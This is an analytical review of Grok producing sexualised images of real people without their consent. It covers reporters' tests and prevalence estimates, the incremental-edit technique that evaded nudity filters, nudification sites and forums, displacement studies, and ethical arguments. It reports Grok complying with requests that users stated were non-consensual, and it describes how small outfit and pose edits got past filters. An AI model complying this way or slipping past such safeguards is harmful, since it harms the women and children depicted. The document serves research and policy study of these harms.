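The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot, rather than its public account, in the second half of January. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the person in the photograph was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second.

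Assistants normally cannot check whether the person depicted has consented, but here the reporter making the request had already said that the person had not. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporter also described the person as especially vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter said that the purpose was to degrade them. Lack of information therefore does not explain why Grok complied.

Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven replies. At other times it gave a generic error, did not respond, or drew a different person. Three rival chatbots declined the same or nearly identical requests. Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds, but with so few requests this could be chance. xAI did not say whether it had changed anything.

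In April, NewsX reported that an NBC News review had found dozens of non-consensual sexualised images publicly shared on X in the previous month. In June, WIRED found explicit AI-made images of famous women on Grok's website, and xAI removed the identified links, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. These investigations show that such images were still available, but not how common they were, because the journalists were looking for examples.

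By November, when Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, the company was blaming users who had broken its rules. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes its statement that people seeking sexual images of minors had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some of them may have, but that does not explain the surge in late December, when AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough. The company also says that its protections block "explicit" images of real people, which would still allow many pictures that are sexual but not explicit.

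### Two estimates of the January peak

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January (dates from Holyrood). CCDH used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to assess whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the person looked, Red Hot Cyber reports. The model classified 12,995 images, or 65%, as sexualised. CCDH applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

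The random sample is large enough that the sampling error in the 65% figure is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is much less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who looked like children and scaled that up to about 23,000. Sampling error gives a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for a model's mistakes about age.

The bigger uncertainty is what "sexualised" means. CCDH counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. As SpaceDaily points out, CCDH did not report how many of the people shown had not consented. Some of the 3 million images may have shown the users themselves or invented people.

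Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model identified the images that contained women and another the sexual ones, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised images of women. Applying that share to the 4.4 million images posted over nine days gives 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

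The New York Times's figure of 41% is lower than CCDH's 65% partly because it leaves out men. In *Grok Unleashed*, the data report behind the AI Forensics brief, Bouchaud (2026) found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women. If the same was true of CCDH's sample, about 53% of its images were sexualised images of women. Leaving out men would then account for roughly half the gap, and the New York Times's more cautious approach may account for the rest.

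Other counts from about the same time also differed. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. TechSpot reports a calculation that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. All four figures indicate that sexualised images made up a large part of Grok's output, but they vary too much to treat 3 million as a count of abused people, or even of abusive images.

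### The count after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues collected their data between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after both restrictions. They asked X for official access under a European law that lets researchers study large platforms, but X declined. So they set up ten accounts that, at random times each day, visited the page listing Grok's public replies and saved the most recent conversations. This gave them about 2 million conversations, approximately a random sample of Grok's public activity.

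Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these conversations. The images in 1,436 were no longer available, perhaps because users had deleted them or X had taken them down, which left 50,041 conversations to analyse. Even if all 1,436 had contained a sexualised deepfake, the final rate would still have been below 6%.

The researchers used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, to compare the pictures before and after editing and to classify, using the surrounding conversation, whether the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 cases as meeting both criteria. One of the researchers reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Using one reviewer exposed fewer people to disturbing pictures but made the result depend on one person's judgement.

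Three annotators labelled the same 200 conversations and sometimes disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.725 on whether the user had made such a request and 0.736 on whether Grok had complied.

The same 200 conversations suggest that 3.05% could be too low. Qwen3.5 found 98.5% of the requests that the annotators had recognised, which the paper takes as a sign that it missed few cases. But the team deliberately drew half of the sample from conversations the model had flagged, whereas it flagged only about 5% of the full set. The 98.5% works out at one missed request among the 100 unflagged conversations in the sample. The full set had about 47,000 unflagged conversations, so the same miss rate there would add some 470 cases and raise the overall rate to about 4%. A single miss is far too little evidence for a correction, but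 it does mean that a small error rate among unflagged conversations could change the estimate substantially.

Excluding the 57 cases in which users claimed to be the person pictured lowers the rate only to 2.94%, so doubts about consent in those cases hardly affect it.

### Why 65% and 3% do not measure a fall

| Count | Period | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Images of anyone in a sexual position, revealing clothing or suggestive fluid | 65% of 20,000 images |
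| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 525,000 images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok made it | 3.05% of 50,041 conversations |

If a woman posts a holiday photograph of herself in a swimsuit and asks Grok to brighten the sky, CCDH's definition includes the edited image because it shows someone in swimwear. Fontana and colleagues would leave it out because she did not ask Grok to sexualise anybody. They would also leave out an image of an invented woman in underwear. Their percentage would therefore have been lower than CCDH's even if both teams had studied the same week.

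The periods also differ. CCDH covered eleven days at the height of a craze, when anyone could use Grok's account to make images. By late February only subscribers could. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose, fell or stayed the same. It continued throughout their five weeks. The rate was in the low single digits on most days, passed 4% on several, and was slightly above 6% on one.

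The evidence that sexualised output fell in January is better, because one organisation tracked the same kind of content at two times. AI Forensics reports that around half of the images in its sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, and that this dropped below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The Reuters reporters also noticed that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images.

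The cause of the drop is harder to establish. AI Forensics infers that X had added some safeguards, but the drop was already visible by the time X announced its rule on revealing clothing. The percentage could also have fallen because the paywall had changed who could make requests a few days before the announcement, or because some users had lost interest in the joke.

The 3% figure also doesn't measure how often Grok refused. Fontana and colleagues kept only conversations in which Grok had made an image, so their analysis excludes requests it turned down in words. The 1,526 successful requests could have come from 1,600 attempts, which would mean Grok refused about 5% of them, or from 15,000, which would mean it refused about 90%.

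### Abuse by small edits

Fontana and colleagues used a language model to summarise the 1,526 conversations, group the summaries and propose categories of request. They kept 11 categories, and a conversation could belong to several. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60.4% of conversations, a sexualised outfit in 54.1%, and the removal of clothes or an increase in nudity in 42.2%. They asked for props or visual effects in about a quarter, a change to the person's pose or the viewing angle in a fifth, and the enlargement of parts of the body in a tenth. Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of edit.

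More than half of the conversations fell outside the category for removing clothes or increasing nudity. A filter that checked only for nudity or openly sexual words would probably miss many of them. Asking an assistant to change someone's outfit or turn them around is usually harmless, and a reviewer can tell what the user is doing only by considering the photograph, the rest of the request and the finished picture together. Fontana and colleagues therefore want platforms to check the whole exchange before an image appears in public.

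They call this abuse "incremental" and found that small changes add up to a sexual image, whether a user asks for them one by one or all at once. Users may begin with a mild request and push Grok further with each reply, but the categories can't show this because they record which edits a conversation contained, not the order in which users asked for them.

Requests to replace clothing with swimwear made up only 5.2% of the cases, although "bikini" was among the prominent words in the December requests that Bouchaud collected. The January rule may explain the difference. The later study includes only requests that worked, so if Grok was blocking bikinis but allowing other outfits, users could have kept asking for bikinis without appearing in the data. A rule against one kind of clothing can block the requests it targets and still leave most of the problem in place.

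### Who appeared in the images

In 85.9% of the confirmed conversations, the user targeted one person, and 80.9% of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. Both results are fairly reliable, since Qwen3.5 matched the human annotators on apparent gender 99.5% of the time and on the number of people 96% of the time.

The model did much worse at sorting the people into groups. It classed 25.1% as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, but it was right in only 52% of the cases the researchers checked. Human annotators also struggled, because a photograph and a short profile often don't show whether someone has a public career. Fontana and colleagues consider their figure for private individuals conservative, because some people in the other groups may also have been private individuals.

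No small group of celebrities made up most of the targets. The two most frequent, both women entertainers, appeared in 28 conversations each. Donald Trump appeared in 20, and Musk was also among the most frequent targets. Bouchaud's model recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images it examined in December, sexual or not, and he thinks most of the others showed ordinary users or minor influencers.

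Bouchaud found that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, and a manual check of those turned up 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young. Several teenagers posted pictures of themselves with an innocent request to Grok, and other users then replied with sexual requests. Most of the content in his report was still on X when he published it.

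### A small group of repeat requesters

In the conversations that Fontana and colleagues analysed, almost 20,000 people asked Grok for an image, and 839 of them (4.2%) obtained at least one sexualised image of a real person. Most did so only once, but the 170 who did so more than once (20.3% of the 839) accounted for 56.2% of the cases. Nine users accounted for 309 cases, an average of nearly one a day each for five weeks.

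The true concentration is probably greater, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations. A user who appears once in the sample may have made other images outside it.

This pattern makes account restrictions look worthwhile. If X had suspended every user after their first confirmed case, and none had come back under another name, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The other 839 were users' first offences in the data, and only a refusal or a check before publication could have kept those images out of the thread.

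## Studies of nudification tools and forums, and whether demand moves elsewhere

People refused by an assistant have many other tools to turn to. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites that would turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a nude or sexual image, with more than 40 million visitors a month between them. These figures support the common objection that someone who is refused will get the picture elsewhere. Studies of this market describe the alternatives in detail, but none followed users after a refusal to see what they did next.

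### What the nudification sites sell

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 nudification sites in July 2024. They had found 24 through campaign groups and online rankings, but four disappeared before the final analysis. The researchers went through each site as a new customer would, from the home page to deleting the account, and recorded the features it advertised and how it charged. They did not test how well the software worked because they thought it unethical to upload anyone's photograph.

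Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women, and half offered to depict the person in the photograph in a sexual act. Half mentioned that users should have that person's consent, and fewer asked users to confirm that they had it.

Five sites also sold access to their software through a programming interface, so another business could open a site under its own name and send customers' photographs to the original company for processing. The same team, writing for USENIX, a computing research association, added that most of the sites paid people to bring in customers, with commissions of up to 50%. Closing one site may therefore leave its software running, and the people who advertised it can start advertising another.

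The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research charity, found a similar market when it studied these tools between December 2025 and March 2026. Most tools gave away a few images and then charged, sometimes as little as $1 an image. Of the 163 sites accessible in the UK, two checked that users were adults. About half the visits to the ten largest sites came from people who went straight to the address, and a quarter came from search engines. A casual user whom an assistant has just refused would probably start with a search. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which Google, Yahoo and Bing each returned at least one nudification tool in the first 20 results.

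The market's growth rate is harder to measure. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* put traffic at almost 21 million visits in May 2025. The newer total is about twice that, but it covers 181 sites instead of 31 and includes face-swapping and general editing tools that lacked safeguards. The busiest site had almost 4 million visits in the first count and 9 million visitors in the second. This is better evidence of growth, although the wider definition could explain some of the difference too.

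Nudification sites depend on much larger companies. An audit by the news outlet Indicator, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery services to 62 of 85 sites, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Large companies can also make the tools harder to find. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudification apps in both Apple's and Google's app stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. The institute did not measure whether people who would have installed those apps went to the websites instead.

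Some sellers make sexual content with AI to order. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 listings for such content on a well-known freelance site, and 82.8% of them offered features that could produce deepfakes. About three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Many aimed their services at subscription sites where adults sell sexual content, so some of the customers may have wanted pictures of themselves or of invented people.

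### Downloadable models of real people

A requester with some technical skill can avoid nudification websites by running an open-weight model at home. Hobbyists share small add-on models for this purpose, each trained on photographs of one person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two large model-sharing sites for these add-ons. By the end of 2024, 34,439 models on one site were tagged "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times in about two years. They also labelled 2,083 models of real people by hand, and 96% depicted women.

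The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had a tag linking the person to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 photographs to make a model, and many people who are not famous have posted that many online.

Nobody knows how many of the downloads led to sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues found the tag "sexy" on 14.5% of these models and "nude" on 0.2%, which isn't enough to establish Ding and colleagues' description of most of them as sexual. The true share is probably higher than the tags indicate, because the site banned sexual images of real people and uploaders had reason to avoid such words.

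In spring 2025 the site that hosted most of these models banned all depictions of real people. According to a 404 Media report that Ding and colleagues cite, users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to the other site. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) later looked at sexual models that 4chan users recommended to each other. Almost all the links led to one archive, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original host at least once.

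The ban did make some models harder to find, though. Five thousand is only about a seventh of the models Hawkins and colleagues had counted a few months earlier, although others may have reappeared in places nobody checked. Medeiros and colleagues quote a forum user who complained in July 2025 that, since the ban, he could not find models of two of the women he wanted. A determined person could train a new model, but that takes more effort than downloading one.

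### What users find on the forums

Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from a 4chan community and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, written between June and November 2025. The 4chan users mostly posted finished images and exchanged models and instructions, while the Reddit data contained many advertisements for commercial apps. The researchers found 3,683 Reddit submissions that mentioned one of 54 such apps, and two thirds included a referral link that could earn the poster free credits.

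The advertising responded to incentives. In October the company behind the most-mentioned app gave itself the right to cancel its rewards programme and remove users' credits. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users recommended other apps instead.

On 4chan, 71 named users began posting generated images during the study after first taking part in some other way, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who gave technical advice. This suggests a risk that someone who goes to a forum for one picture may learn to make them without any company's help. It doesn't prove that the advice led users to make images, since people who already wanted to make them would have looked for it, and more than 95% of posts were anonymous and could not be traced to a user over time.

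### How the synthetic control study worked

The strongest evidence for displacement comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. A week later MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed because a service provider had withdrawn. The site had opened within a week of Reddit banning its deepfake forum in 2018. The researchers treated the vote and the closure as one event and examined whether activity on three other forums rose or fell afterwards.

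The synthetic control method estimates what would have happened without the event by building a comparison from things the event should not have affected, in this case sections of the same forums that contained other kinds of pornography. Simply comparing posts before and after the event would be misleading, because a forum might have been growing anyway.

Suppose Y is the weekly number of posts in the deepfake section, and X₁, X₂ and so on are the numbers in the other sections. The method sets non-negative weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to one, so that the weighted average w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … follows Y as closely as possible before the event. The same weights give a prediction of Y for each week afterwards. The estimated effect is the difference between Y and that prediction.

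A gap can also open by chance. To check for this, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as though the event had happened there. For each section, they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. On the forum they call Website A, this ratio was 79.1 for posts in the deepfake section, so the typical gap became about nine times as large. This was the highest ratio among the 27 sections tested. The chance of the deepfake section ranking first at random is one in 27, or 0.037.

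The data cover November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the event. Positive numbers in the table mean more activity than predicted.

| Forum and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 |
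| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 |

Some of these increases are large. Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole period, so an extra 737 is a substantial rise. The 4chan board averaged about 10,000 a week. Website B's "AI-generated" section averaged perhaps 900, so its increase was closer to a tenth.

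### How much of the rise was displacement

The results are good evidence that the vote and the closure did not suppress sexual deepfakes across these forums, but weaker evidence that users moved from MrDeepFakes to the other three, since the researchers did not track individuals.

Activity on Website A began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis from 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and found a similar gap of 762.7 posts a week. Users may have moved in anticipation of the American law or in response to the British one, and in either case the closure of MrDeepFakes would not be the original cause.

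The increase also looks too big to have come only from people who used to post on MrDeepFakes. The paper gives that site's lifetime total as 48,734 posts, or about 130 a week over seven years. Website A alone gained more than five times as many. Some of the new contributors may have watched videos on MrDeepFakes without posting there, but general growth is another plausible explanation. Image generators kept improving during 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts without increasing ordinary pornography, and the method would have counted that increase as an effect of the event.

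On Website B, the "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI, including pictures of people who do not exist. The "Fakes" tag is for images altered to look like somebody else, which is closer to a sexualised deepfake. The number of posts under "Fakes" did not change significantly. Users choose their own tags, so some may have moved their deepfakes from one category to the other.

The 4chan result has a different weakness, which is that only ten sections were suitable for the test, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.100. The forum had also been offline for eleven days just before the vote. Many of its users wanted deepfakes that MrDeepFakes did not allow. Cui and colleagues note that MrDeepFakes permitted only celebrities as targets, whereas Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that most requests on the 4chan board seemed to concern private people, including girlfriends, colleagues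 and classmates.

### Why a refusal differs from a closure

The regular users of MrDeepFakes had already gone looking for a specialist site. Many knew what they wanted, and some knew where else to get it. When the site closed, they all lost access at once and could tell each other where to go.

A casual user of an assistant may lack that knowledge. Somebody acting out of curiosity or to amuse friends, as some of the Australian makers did, may not want the picture enough to find an unfamiliar site, trust it with a photograph and possibly pay. Others will, especially those seeking revenge or money. The forum study cannot show what share of people would give up.

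An alternative tool may not fully replace the assistant, because it cannot post the finished picture beneath the target's own post, as Grok did on X. But the alternative can be worse for the person depicted. If an assistant refuses to put her in a bikini, the user might turn to a nudification site that offers full nudity or a sexual act.

The closure and a refusal each affect a single supplier and leave the others running. If one assistant refuses while a rival complies, users can switch in seconds, so displacement could be high even among casual users. As more assistants refuse, requesters have to rely more on specialist tools.

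### Most forum requests get no visible response

Cui and colleagues' study of 4chan gives some idea of how well one alternative, asking on a forum, works for people who cannot make the images themselves. They collected 80,366 posts from the forum's adult request board over 41 days between January and March 2026. A language model identified 16,876 posts asking for sexual deepfakes, of which 12,615 (74.75%) were about people who were not celebrities. In a manual check of 200 posts, the model was right 95% of the time about whether a post was a request. A separate classifier for celebrities was right 88% of the time, so the split between celebrities and other people is less certain.

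The researchers present this as a shift from celebrities to ordinary people, and it may be one. But earlier studies looked at sites such as MrDeepFakes, whose rules excluded ordinary people, and at public model libraries, where famous faces attract the most downloads. Requests for pictures of private individuals could already have been common in places these studies didn't cover.

To find out which requests succeeded, the team used face recognition to search each thread for a sexual image of the person in the request. Where a request had no photograph, they searched for the person's name. They found a match for 3,814 requests, or 22.60%. The rate was slightly lower for non-celebrities (21.72%) than for celebrities (25.21%).

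That figure could be too low or too high. Cui and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because face recognition misses people whose faces are unclear. They also could not see images that makers sent privately. But a matching face shows only that the thread contained an image of the same person, which someone might have posted for another reason.

Medeiros and colleagues report a far lower rate for a 4chan community: 62 responses to 17,702 requests for images, or 0.4%. This was a different board, where users mostly wanted images of celebrities. The researchers analysed only text, and they counted a response only if it was a reply containing media or a resource. They would have missed anyone who posted a picture without replying to the request, so 0.4% is almost certainly too low. Even at the higher rate, more than three quarters of requests had no visible result.

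The forum depends on relatively few makers. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five sexual deepfakes, and together they had posted about a fifth of everything the team found. One posted 780. These makers had started the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most prolific maker opened a new thread. Demand is therefore partly a response to supply. If people ask more often when they can see someone granting requests, an assistant that complies in public could attract requests that would not otherwise exist, and refusing them would prevent some images that no other tool would have made.

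These makers could also absorb only limited demand, as they matched about 93 requests a day across the whole board. The New York Times estimated that Grok was posting around 200,000 sexualised images of women a day in early January. Even if only a small fraction showed real women who had not consented, forum volunteers could not have replaced those images. The commercial sites could have replaced many more, because their software serves every paying customer automatically.

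Some makers also told requesters that they were more likely to help those who gave the target's name and their relationship to her. That may put off a casual requester, but it makes the result worse for the woman depicted, since strangers then have both the picture and her identity.

Refusals by the main assistants would do little to stop the makers. Cui and colleagues traced most of the videos, and a large share of the images, to open-weight models. But three quarters of the people asking for pictures got no visible result, even on a board full of skilled makers, which suggests that not everyone can easily obtain one. Many requesters either did not know about the commercial sites or were unwilling to use them, and some may have wanted the picture for free.

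### What would measure displacement after a refusal

The effect of refusing depends on how many images refused users obtain elsewhere, as a share of the images the assistant refused to make. Suppose an assistant refuses 1,000 requests for one image each, and 300 of those users try another source. If they all ask on a forum and 22.6% succeed, they obtain about 68 images and the refusals prevent 932. If all 300 use a commercial site that works every time, the refusals prevent 700. If each of them makes four images there, the total is 1,200, more than the assistant would have made. All these numbers are invented except the 22.6%. Besides the share of users who look elsewhere, researchers would need to know how many images those users made, how explicit the images were and whether anyone shared them.

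An AI company's own records can show whether a refused user rewords the request, stops asking or returns the next day, but not whether the user goes to another company's site. Researchers could study this with a panel of volunteers who let them record their browsing, checking whether people visit nudification sites more often in the hours after a refusal than at other times. The panel would have to be very large because few volunteers would make these requests, and people who agree to such monitoring may behave better than those who don't.

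A company could test whether one kind of refusal sends fewer people elsewhere by randomly varying how it refuses, for example by giving some users an error message and others a reason, and comparing what they do next. This would not show how many images refusing prevents compared with complying. The obvious way to measure that would be to grant a random half of the requests, which would be unethical.

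Researchers could also use sudden changes in an assistant's rules to test whether demand moves elsewhere. X restricted Grok's image-making on 9 and 14 January 2026, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue was studying the nudification market. Weekly visitor numbers for nudification sites could show whether traffic jumped after either date, but heavy news coverage of Grok in the same weeks may have sent curious people to the sites anyway. A restriction introduced in some countries before others would be a cleaner test. Researchers could then use the synthetic control method on each country's traffic.

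The cheapest way to learn whether refusals move demand elsewhere would be to ask the people who make the images. Surveys already ask adults whether they have made a sexual deepfake. They could also ask whether a tool had ever refused to make one, and whether the person then stopped, tried again or went somewhere else. The surveys would need to include people who had only tried to make one, because otherwise they would miss anyone who gave up after a refusal.

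## Ethical arguments about private images and the assistant's part in them

Philosophers have taken up the question of whether an image wrongs someone who never finds out about it, because interviews cannot answer it. The question matters to AI companies because a requester who promises to keep an image private is in effect claiming that nobody will be hurt.

### The pervert's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Öhman posed the problem in 2020 with a thought experiment that *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) takes up again. A woman posts ordinary videos of herself online. A man feeds them into an AI program and makes a pornographic deepfake of her. She can never find out, and nobody else can ever see it. Öhman thought most people would still consider this wrong, although he admitted he had no data to prove it.

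He called the puzzle the "pervert's dilemma". It consists of three claims that each look plausible but cannot all be true:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally permissible.
3. If nobody else can ever see the deepfake or learn of it, no morally relevant difference separates it from the fantasy.

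Effort does not explain the moral difference between a private deepfake and a sexual fantasy, because an elaborate fantasy can take more work than a picture made with one click. In Öhman's view, the fact that a deepfake is a file does not explain it either. Files are dangerous because they can spread, and the thought experiment rules that out.

One way to resolve the dilemma is to accept that making a deepfake for private use is permissible. Prindle Institute's *Deepfake Porn and the Pervert's Dilemma* separates images made for personal satisfaction from images used to bully, harass and demean, and raises the question of whether making the picture is itself unethical. Anyone who thinks an act is wrong only if it harms somebody has little reason to think so. On that view, making the image is morally like daydreaming, and the maker does wrong only if he shares it.

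Public opinion is against him, since most of the people Brigham and colleagues surveyed objected even to a partner making a sexual deepfake of them for private pleasure. But nobody had assured them that the video could never leak, so some may have been objecting to that risk.

Öhman's own solution is that the answer depends on how much of the surrounding society one considers. The man's deepfake is no worse than a fantasy when considered alone, but deepfake pornography as a practice is made mostly by men, shows mostly women, and helps to reduce women as a group to sexual objects. No single video makes the practice what it is, just as no single grain makes a heap of sand. He argues that sexual fantasy has no comparable role because it is not something that one sex does to the other.

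That doesn't explain how the video wrongs the woman in it. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, sympathises with arguments about harm to women as a group but raises the same objection to them. Kirkpatrick imagines a deepfake of a rich, white, heterosexual man and suspects most people would think it wronged him too, though gender oppression cannot be the reason. Öhman's solution also gives each maker an excuse, because he can truthfully say that the practice would be just as harmful without his picture.

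### Accounts that depend on somebody seeing the image

de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, begins with the depicted person's identity. Her premises are that a person's face and voice are central to who they are, and that identity forms partly through dealings with other people. A realistic fake interferes with that process, so she thinks people have a moral right to influence how others realistically portray them. She does not condemn every deepfake. Her test is whether the depicted person would object, whether the fake deceives viewers and what its maker intended.

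In a related argument from 2023, Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins hold that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, because people need some control over their relationships. They argue that distributing a sexualised deepfake violates that right, and that a realistic video is especially bad because viewers find it hard to doubt what they seem to have seen.

Kirkpatrick objects to both accounts on the grounds that a hidden image changes nobody's view of the person, since its only viewer already knows it is fake. Story and Jenkins largely accept this and doubt that someone who makes such an image and takes care to keep it private is doing anything inherently wrong. They still find it worrying, because the maker may treat the woman differently afterwards.

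They also doubt that many people could keep the image secret. Perfect secrecy would require something like an isolated computer in a bunker, and the apps that make these images probably have a share button. This suggests a simpler argument, that it is wrong to expose someone to a serious risk for one's own pleasure without asking them. The Reddit accounts of partners and brothers who came across folders of images show that the risk is real. But the argument doesn't solve the dilemma, because it applies only to carelessness with the file and so doesn't rule out making an image and deleting it at once.

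Kirkpatrick also describes a case in which the image spreads but reveals nothing new. A pornographic actor has performed in a widely available film. Somebody hires a body double to re-enact one scene frame by frame, then uses AI to add the actor's face. Kirkpatrick thinks the actor still has a complaint, and that it concerns who made the performance. The complaint can't be that the fake gives viewers a false idea of the actor or reveals something private, because it shows only what the actor really did and agreed to release.

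### Accounts on which making the image is already wrong

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call deepfake pornography "virtual domination". They start from the feminist idea that objectifying a person means treating them as a thing without a will of their own. Reddit users treated actresses this way when they ordered custom videos of them in particular sex acts. Feminists disagree about whether ordinary pornography objectifies women, partly because some performers choose how they appear in it. That defence does not apply to these deepfakes, because neither the woman whose face appears nor the performer whose body appears has agreed.

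One difficulty for Rini and Cohen's account is that a woman in a fantasy also does whatever the man imagining her wants. If total control over an imaginary version of somebody is domination, then the fantasy is wrong too, and the account condemns more than most people would accept. If it isn't, they need to explain why creating a file makes a moral difference.

Benn argues that a sexual image requires its own consent, because agreeing to sex does not mean agreeing to be recorded. Couples filmed by hidden cameras in holiday flats, for example, have agreed only to the sex. She then asks what makes an image "of" somebody. It may look like them or derive from a photograph of them, and a deepfake usually does both. Likeness alone is not enough. In an example she takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace Winston Churchill's face, but it has not drawn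 Churchill, because it has never seen him. But a blurred photograph is still a photograph of someone even if nobody could recognise them.

Benn argues that editing a photograph does not break its link to the person in it. Victorian studios removed freckles and slimmed waists, and some phone apps apply a filter before the user takes the picture, so no sharp line separates unedited photographs from edited ones. If a sexual photograph requires consent, so does an edited version. She adds that an innocent photograph requires consent once somebody turns it into pornography. Children cannot consent, so any such image of a real child wrongs that child.

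Her definition, which she borrows from Michael Rea, is roughly that an image is pornography if it is reasonable to expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. The definition does not require nudity, and it fits the pictures Grok made by changing an outfit or a pose.

Benn is more convincing about images that were sexual from the start than about images made sexual by editing. Unlike a hidden camera, a deepfake doesn't record something that happened, and Benn herself accepts that it intrudes on no actual private act. Someone who sees the private deepfake as a kind of fantasy will reply that inventing a sexual scene has never required consent, whether in the mind or on a computer.

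Kirkpatrick tries to show what the computer changes, starting with acts that wrong people without harming them, such as trespassing in a house and leaving no trace. In another example, a man owes £50 and intends to pay, but his creditor first steals his chequebook, forges his signature and writes himself a cheque for £50. The creditor receives no more than he was due, but he has made a decision that belonged to the debtor. Kirkpatrick thinks people have a similar authority over their faces and voices, and that a deepfake violates it by using them to fabricate a performance the person never gave. On this view, labelling the picture as fake does not remove the wrong, just as admitting to the forgery would not excuse the creditor.

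A fantasy creates nothing outside the mind, even if the person is looking at a yearbook photograph. A portrait exists outside the mind, but Kirkpatrick regards it as the painter's interpretation of the subject, made with the painter's own skill.

This last distinction is the weak point. Öhman imagined a man who draws realistic sexual pictures of women he has seen that day and later destroys them. If such a drawing were indistinguishable from a generated picture, and both stayed hidden, it would be strange if only one of them wronged the woman. The account also covers trivial edits. Somebody who uses AI to put a party hat on a friend has used the friend's face as raw material without asking, so Kirkpatrick needs a further reason why a sexual picture is so much worse. Kirkpatrick also concedes that there is a stalemate between people who think the private deepfake is wrong and people who don't.

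In *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, Young (2026) treats the wrong as a matter of degree. The title refers to a *Star Trek* episode in which an engineer makes interactive copies of his colleagues, one of them sexualised, for his own amusement. Young argues for a presumptive right against such copies, so anyone who makes one needs a good enough reason. If somebody uses a copy once in private and deletes it, the depicted person's claim may be very weak. The claim becomes stronger if they keep, share or sell the copy.

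This also seems the most reasonable view of still images. Even a weak claim can be decisive when there is little against it, and the man in Öhman's case loses little without the deepfake because he can still have the fantasy.

### Why a request to an assistant is a different case

Öhman imagined an image that was certain to stay secret, but an assistant has only the requester's promise. The photograph and the finished picture also normally pass through a company's computers, so even at the start the requester is not the only one who has the image. The makers in the Australian interviews had all shared their images, and an assistant cannot tell such people from those who would keep the picture to themselves.

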